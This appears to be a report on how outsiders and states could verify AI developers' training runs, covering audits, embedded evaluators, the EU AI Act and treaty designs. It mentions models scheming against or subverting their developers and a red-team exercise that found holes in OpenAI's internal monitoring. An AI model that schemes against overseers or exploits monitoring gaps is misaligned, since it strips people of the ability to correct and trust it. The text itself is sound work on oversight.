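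The missing knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Inspectors could fine-tune a model to test a developer's claim that it filtered the training data, using these figures as a rough guide. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. The result concerns factual knowledge in fairly small models, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from permitted text.

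Influence estimates are a way to predict the effect of removing data without repeating the training. For a single small training step, the fall in the loss on a test question is approximately

step size × (slope of the loss on the training example) × (slope of the loss on the test question)

where each slope describes how the loss changes with the weight. Take the one-weight model from the zero-knowledge example, with w = 3 and a step size of ¼, and let the loss be half the squared error. For the training example (input 2, answer 4), the slope is (6 − 4) × 2 = 4. For a test question with input 1 and answer 1, it is (3 − 1) × 1 = 2. The estimate is ¼ × 4 × 2 = 2. In fact, the step lowers the weight to 2 and the loss from 2 to 0.5, a fall of only 1.5, because the slope changes along the way.

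Calculating influence estimates for a real model involves billions of weights and adds up many steps, so the errors can grow. The estimates also assign credit to one example at a time and can miss the effect of removing a whole group of similar documents. They are most useful for choosing which data to leave out of an actual counterfactual run.

### What an outsider can ask for

An outsider can start by testing the checkpoints from before and after a training stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test, costing about three dollars, of Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics problems. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems when both models had 64 attempts. One small run proves little about RL in general, and the 2.1-point difference could partly be noise. But such tests are cheap enough that a developer that has kept its checkpoints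 has no good reason to refuse them.

The outsider can request counterfactual runs to find out which ingredient of a stage produced the gain. For a short, late stage such as distillation, the developer can start from the checkpoint saved before it, repeat the stage at full scale with permitted data, and then repeat whatever training followed. This avoids extrapolating from small models. It may take a few per cent of the original run's compute, or much more if a long RL stage followed.

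To test an ingredient of pretraining, the inspector has to use smaller models. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, takes about 1% as much compute. Suppose the inspector asks for runs at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the original compute, with and without the ingredient, using three seeds for each combination. The 18 runs would take about 8.4% as much compute as the original and would show whether the effect grows with scale, at least over a tenfold range of compute.

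Both sides of the comparison need equally careful tuning. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold advantage for one popular optimizer over an older one, but cite work in which better settings almost closed that gap. A developer that tunes only the recipe it prefers could make a method look much more or less important than it is. The inspector can prevent this by fixing the tests, the random seeds and an equal tuning budget for both sides before the runs begin, and by repeating a sample of the runs afterward.

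### Anthropic's interviews about Mythos Preview

Interviews take no compute and can cover research that left few records. Anthropic relied on them to explain why Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend of its earlier models. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, so the faster progress raised the question of whether earlier Claude models had sped up the research.

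Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

The interviews are reasonable evidence about who did the research, because the people involved were in the best position to know, but they are much weaker evidence about what made the model better. "Human research" could mean a new RL method, better data or a more efficient design, and the interviews don't measure how many points any of these added. Anthropic's argument also covers only the gains the company could identify, and it doesn't give their share of the total.

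A larger training run could account for some of the rest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ FLOP. That would roughly match the industry's long-term trend in training compute, but it could still be a larger increase than usual for Anthropic. This explanation is compatible with the interviews, since human researchers also decide to train larger models.

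Anthropic's other arguments are mostly about how much AI speeds up research. In an informal, voluntary poll with 130 responses, its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculates that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and thinks a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain would already speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. Both estimates concern the effect of Mythos Preview on later models, so neither can explain what improved Mythos Preview itself.

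First accounts of what an AI model contributed to research need checking. Early users of Mythos Preview claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a model's help if it was spread over many small tasks. Anthropic admits that it followed up only the claims that favoured the model.

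An outside reviewer could interview the researchers separately and compare their accounts with dated design documents, the code history and logs of how they used Claude. The reviewer should also ask for test runs with and without each advance. Anthropic says promising ideas need testing at scale, so it probably has some of these runs already. If the performance gap between runs with and without an advance held or widened across several model sizes, that would support crediting the advance with part of the jump and help estimate roughly how large that part was.

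## Who inspects: audits of developers and agreements between states

An outside reviewer can ask Anthropic for its test runs, but Anthropic is free to refuse. Inspectors cannot use re-execution methods without the checkpoints, so an audit scheme or treaty has to secure access to them as well as provide a method.

The inspector needs a right of access that specifies which files it covers, because testing a model produces only scores, and an inspector may also need the training data, checkpoints and grader inputs. The developer needs a duty to keep those records so that they are available to inspect. Rules must also protect secrets, and it matters a great deal who decides what counts as a secret. Before the first check fails, the two sides should agree on a procedure for anomalies and a penalty that outweighs what a violator could expect to gain.

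Companies have so far given outsiders some access in return for a large say in what those outsiders publish. Record-keeping requirements and penalties for violations are much rarer.

### Reviews that the developer invites

Anthropic invited METR to review a 2025 report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the people using them, and METR published its review that October. METR lists the kinds of public evidence Anthropic relied on, including capability tests, an alignment audit, experiments on models deliberately given bad traits, and the behaviour of models already in use. Nearly all of this describes finished models, so METR was mostly judging an argument about behaviour rather than a record of training. METR did not think its review process would work against a developer trying to game it.

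An invited reviewer can still disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. The review did not oblige Anthropic to change anything, but readers learned from it that the evidence was weak.

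METR also ran a pilot with four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. This is much better than testing a public chatbot, but it doesn't show how the models came to reason as they do.

Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models scheme against their developers, proposes that outsiders routinely inspect the training itself. Its "training-run assessment" could cover intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts during RL, the tasks and reward signals, the fine-tuning data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess scheming. Such an assessment might also find a grader that reads the chain of thought,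 which a test of the finished model would almost certainly miss.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

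Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR can therefore probably see many training records, although customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. If "architecture" includes the number of weights, METR could not use the rule of six FLOP per weight per token to check how much computation a run used.

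The terms of an audit cover what evaluators can publish as well as what they can access. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, says that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports.

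Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. But it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.

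The first large test of these rules came three weeks later, in an assessment of how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

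Readers therefore have the judgement of people who saw the evidence, and they know roughly what is missing. But they can't repeat the reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusion in a way that readers of the published report can't, provided it reached its own conclusion before reading METR's.

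A separate problem is whether evaluators are independent of the developer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, is paying for the work directly, and already ran a joint business group with the firm. Tom's Guide cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also chose METR's reviewers, although they have less to lose from an unwelcome finding.

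### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems "based on what each evaluation needs". The lists of what each assessor will receive are narrower, and thezvi reproduces many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

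| Assessor | What it will examine | Training material on its list |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Checkpoints, the model's attempts during training, monitoring records |
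| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not listed in detail |

These pilots go well beyond testing a finished model. METR and Apollo should be able to compare checkpoints, and METR can read what the model did in training. But neither list includes the exact text that the graders received, where OpenAI found its own mistake in May. Apollo might get this text as "relevant training data" or under OpenAI's more general promise of source code. Redwood estimates that reading a useful sample of these inputs takes only a few hours, so an assessor could demand access to them without taking on much extra work.

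METR will set its own priorities, but only within one run that OpenAI has selected. Its results cannot show whether other runs had the same problems, or whether there was a run that nobody told METR about. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Monitoring records that show no incidents will also be weak evidence that none occurred. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

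The contracts restrict what the assessors can report as well as what they can see. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six from Apollo that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

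Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar conditions for six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has some power over the company, could therefore learn of a serious problem in an unreleased model without the public finding out.

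None of this amounts to the employee-like access that Altman promised, as Transluce itself says. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to add people to the list, that such evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

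The restriction on conversations seems more damaging than the short duration. Staff know which logs are incomplete and which runs have misleading names, and an assessor who can't speak to them freely may never learn what to request. Thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An auditor checking this would start from the list of commitments and ask for evidence on each.

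More time would also help auditors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recalls that the outside investigators of the summer's attack on Hugging Face spent only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. An RL run can produce far more text than any team can read, so access to all of it is of little use without the time and computing power to search it.

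### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

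The auditor checks whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work. This could include reading training records, but the commitments do not give the auditor a right to see them. The accord also specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could comply by opening its RL logs, and another by letting a consultant interview the monitoring team.

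The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. Reuters reports that by 31 December 2026 they agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By that date, each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Even if every company meets the deadlines, they will have only auditors and procedures by the end of January, and findings about how anyone trained a model will take longer.

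The accord sets no penalty for missing a date. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord allows for its steps to become law later. For now, consequences have to come from outside the accord. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over relevant records that a voluntary auditor could not demand.

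### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can inspect general-purpose AI models without an invitation from the developer. Developers must keep technical documentation covering the model's design, the training process, the data and its sources, and the computation used. The Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code.

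These powers cover training, but a description of a training run contains much less information than a transcript of it. A developer could truthfully report its total FLOP and summarize its data without giving the Commission any checkpoints. To re-run a segment of training, the Commission would have to argue that it needed the checkpoints to assess compliance, and the developer would need to have kept them.

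The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer, but it does not cap computation. A developer close to the threshold therefore has a reason to understate its total. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on these models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information.

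For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine is €300 million, which would not deter a violation worth more than that. But the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. That would take away part of the gain as well as add a penalty, and could be the more serious threat for a large developer.

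### What the treaty designs restrict

A company that refuses an inspection can face a fine or a court order, but no court can compel a government in the same way. Agreements between states therefore rely more on physical checks and on what each side gets in return.

Scher and colleagues' draft, written at MIRI, is the strictest of the main designs. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor mid-sized ones. To enforce this cap, members would track AI chips from the factory onwards and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at a monitored site. A group of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about five years to reach the cap, so members could ignore smaller clusters as long as nobody links many of them together.

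Baker and colleagues ask how states could verify whatever rule they agree on for work that uses thousands of chips, including rules that let large-scale training continue. They do not propose a particular limit. Their design has six layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat all of them.

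If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and the layers were independent, together they would expose it about 88% of the time. A state that found one way to fool all three technical layers and one way to silence its staff would in effect face only two layers, and the chance of exposure would fall to 51%. Most of the devices do not exist yet, so nobody can measure how independent they are. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they work best in countries where whistleblowers can expect not to be imprisoned.

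*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, compares several possible agreements and concludes that states could probably verify many of them without speculative advances in technology. Baker and colleagues sound less optimistic about hardware, but the two reports agree that states would have to prepare before an agreement came into force. An agreement made in a crisis would have to use whatever equipment was ready.

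| Design | What it restricts | Main checks | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above a FLOP cap, and some research | Chip tracking, monitored sites, inspections, interviews | Research that needs few chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Whatever rule states agree on for large-scale work | Chip features, attached devices, people | Much of the hardware is unbuilt or untested |
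| Harack, Trager and colleagues | Depends on which of several agreements states choose | Depends on the agreement | Needs preparation before it starts |

### Policing research into forbidden methods

A cap on FLOP gets weaker as methods improve, so Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as training. Their draft agreement covers research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. It includes the second category because many of the proposed monitors detect heavy traffic between machines, which low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo reduce.

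Chip counts hardly help enforce the ban on research. Gundlach and colleagues learned a lot about which methods scale well from models with at most 29 million weights, and a single chip can train a model of that size. Each government would have to ban the research in its own law and keep track of the people and organisations able to do it. The coalition's inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and collect reports from whistleblowers.

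Interviews work reasonably well when the people answering have little reason to lie. But a government running a secret research programme would choose the interviewees and prepare them for the questions. Inspectors could instead look for indirect signs, such as well-known researchers who stop publishing or move to an institute with no obvious purpose. These signs justify more questions but prove very little, since people also stop publishing when they retire or change careers.

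Defining forbidden research is also a problem. The mathematics that makes a language model more efficient may also improve weather forecasts, so a broad ban could stop much harmless work. Researchers could evade a narrow ban by relabeling their work. The draft would let a technical body update the list of restricted research to cover new methods, but this would leave researchers unsure what will be legal next year.

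The ban may still be worth trying because it doesn't have to catch every researcher. A secret method only produces a dangerous model when someone uses it in a training run, and the chip controls might still catch a run large enough to do that. The ban slows the decline in how much computation such a run needs. It would fail if one discovery reduced that amount so far that the run fitted on unregistered chips, and neither interviews nor chip counts give much protection against that.

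### Halting training or verifying permitted training

A first agreement could ban all large-scale training and allow only inference, or it could allow training under rules and require verification that each run obeyed them. The choice affects which technology has to be ready.

A halt is simpler to check because the inspector does not need to understand the training. Network taps, bandwidth limits and memory wipes can be set to allow inference and obstruct everything else. The inspector does not have to read graders or search datasets, and the developer does not have to expose its training methods. Data centre traffic that looks like large-scale training is a violation, whatever the training was for.

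Verifying permitted training would require nearly all the verification methods that are still missing. Inspectors would need transcripts, re-runs or proofs for every large run, and someone would have to turn a rule such as "keep the chain of thought monitorable" into a test with a pass mark. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system of proofs is about three years from a deployable version, and it excludes RL. A developer could also easily hide a forbidden dataset of 54 million tokens in a declared run of trillions, which would not be possible under a halt because there would be no declared runs.

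The main objection to a halt is political. A state that expects to benefit from better models has less reason to join an agreement that forbids them, and more reason to cheat or leave. Developers also train models to remove faults, including dangerous ones. A complete halt would block these repairs, even to a model that millions of people were already using. If the agreement allowed exceptions for repairs, inspectors would still have to verify the permitted training.

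The technical advantage is also smaller than it looks, because a state with some hidden chips could pass off most of the computation in RL as inference. An inference-only rule would let researchers keep using existing models in their work, and the results would be available when the halt ended.

The strongest argument for a halt is therefore that states could put one in place quickly. If they wanted an agreement within months, they could install crude limits on communication and accept that these would slow some kinds of training more than others. They could then permit declared runs one category at a time, beginning with the fine-tuning of existing models, for which re-execution takes little computation. The agreement would have to specify which tests a verification method must pass before training resumes. Otherwise, one side could make the halt permanent by objecting to every method.

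If states have several years to prepare, developing checks for permitted training from the start makes more sense. These checks would also detect training during a halt, whereas an inspector can't use a bandwidth limit to determine whether a permitted run followed the rules. Scher and colleagues' draft already combines the two approaches by prohibiting the largest runs and permitting smaller ones under monitoring.

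### Telling a fault from a violation

Under any of these designs, some checks will fail even when the developer is honest. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the upper limit in Su and colleagues' tests, 78% of audits with 300 checks would include at least one such failure.

The steps of increasing disclosure proposed in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* could separate these faults from violations. Each step would reveal more about the prover's work, so the verifier could take it only if the previous one had left the question open. The steps might look like this:

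1. The sealed site repeats the failed segment on each side's computers. The verifier learns only whether it fails again.
2. The prover hands over error logs for the chips involved, and the site re-runs the neighbouring segments.
3. Inspectors run additional programs on the code and data for that segment, still inside the sealed site.
4. Inspectors examine the machines and interview the engineers, and a joint commission decides whether the cause was an error or intent.

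This example shows why the early steps are worth having. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the prover has falsified 1% of its segments, and the verifier checks 300 of them. The percentages for the second and third rows below are assumptions.

| What happens | Chance if the prover is honest | Chance if it is cheating | Probability of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one check fails | 78% | 99% | 6% |
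| The same segment fails again | 10% | 95% | 39% |
| The prover cannot document a fault | 10% | 90% | 85% |

The first failure hardly changes the probability, and a public accusation at that point would almost certainly be wrong. By the third row, the verifier has good grounds for a physical inspection. If the prover had documented a fault, the probability would have dropped back to about 7%, and the verifier would have learned nothing about the model.

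A verifier might invent failures to get a look at the prover's secrets. Limiting the number of disputed segments per year would help, as would requiring both sides' computers to reproduce the failure before the next step begins. The verifier, in turn, has to worry about delay, because a thousand H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so a three-month dispute could outlast the violation. Each step therefore needs a deadline, and the chips in question should stay idle or under closer monitoring until the dispute is resolved. Missing a deadline without a good reason should count against the prover.

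Some cases will remain unresolved because a fault may have destroyed the logs a prover needed to prove its innocence. Treating the loss as a minor record-keeping breach, with a penalty that grows each time, avoids having to prove intent. An honest prover should rarely lose the logs it needs, while a cheat that relied on this excuse would soon face larger penalties.

### The precedent of missile telemetry

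The START treaty of 1991 shows that rivals can exchange technical records about their most important weapons. During a test flight, a missile transmits readings from its instruments, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. With few exceptions, the treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from encrypting these signals. It also required each side to give the other its recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Analysts could use the readings to estimate how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released.

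A training transcript is also a technical record that the owner makes for its own engineers, and it would similarly let a rival check a limit without watching every step. START also dealt with the problem that raw readings mean little to someone who doesn't know which instrument produced them. AI agreements will face the same problem, since a verifier would struggle to interpret a checkpoint without software versions or batch sizes.

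Unlike a missile launch, a training run gives off no signal that would let the other side know there is a record to ask for. Satellites and radar can detect a launch, and in the START years each side could also pick up much of the telemetry with its own antennas and compare it with the recording it later received. The verifier of a training run would have to establish from chip counts and network taps that the run took place, and would have no recording of its own to compare with the prover's.

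Sharing telemetry also lets a country reveal what a missile can do without handing over the missile. A checkpoint is a working copy of the model, so AI agreements need sealed sites, whereas START could rely on tapes. New START, the successor treaty that expired in February 2026, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year and let the testing side choose which ones. That was acceptable for a measure meant mainly to build confidence, but in an audit of training, a prover that could choose which segments were checked would only have to run those segments honestly.
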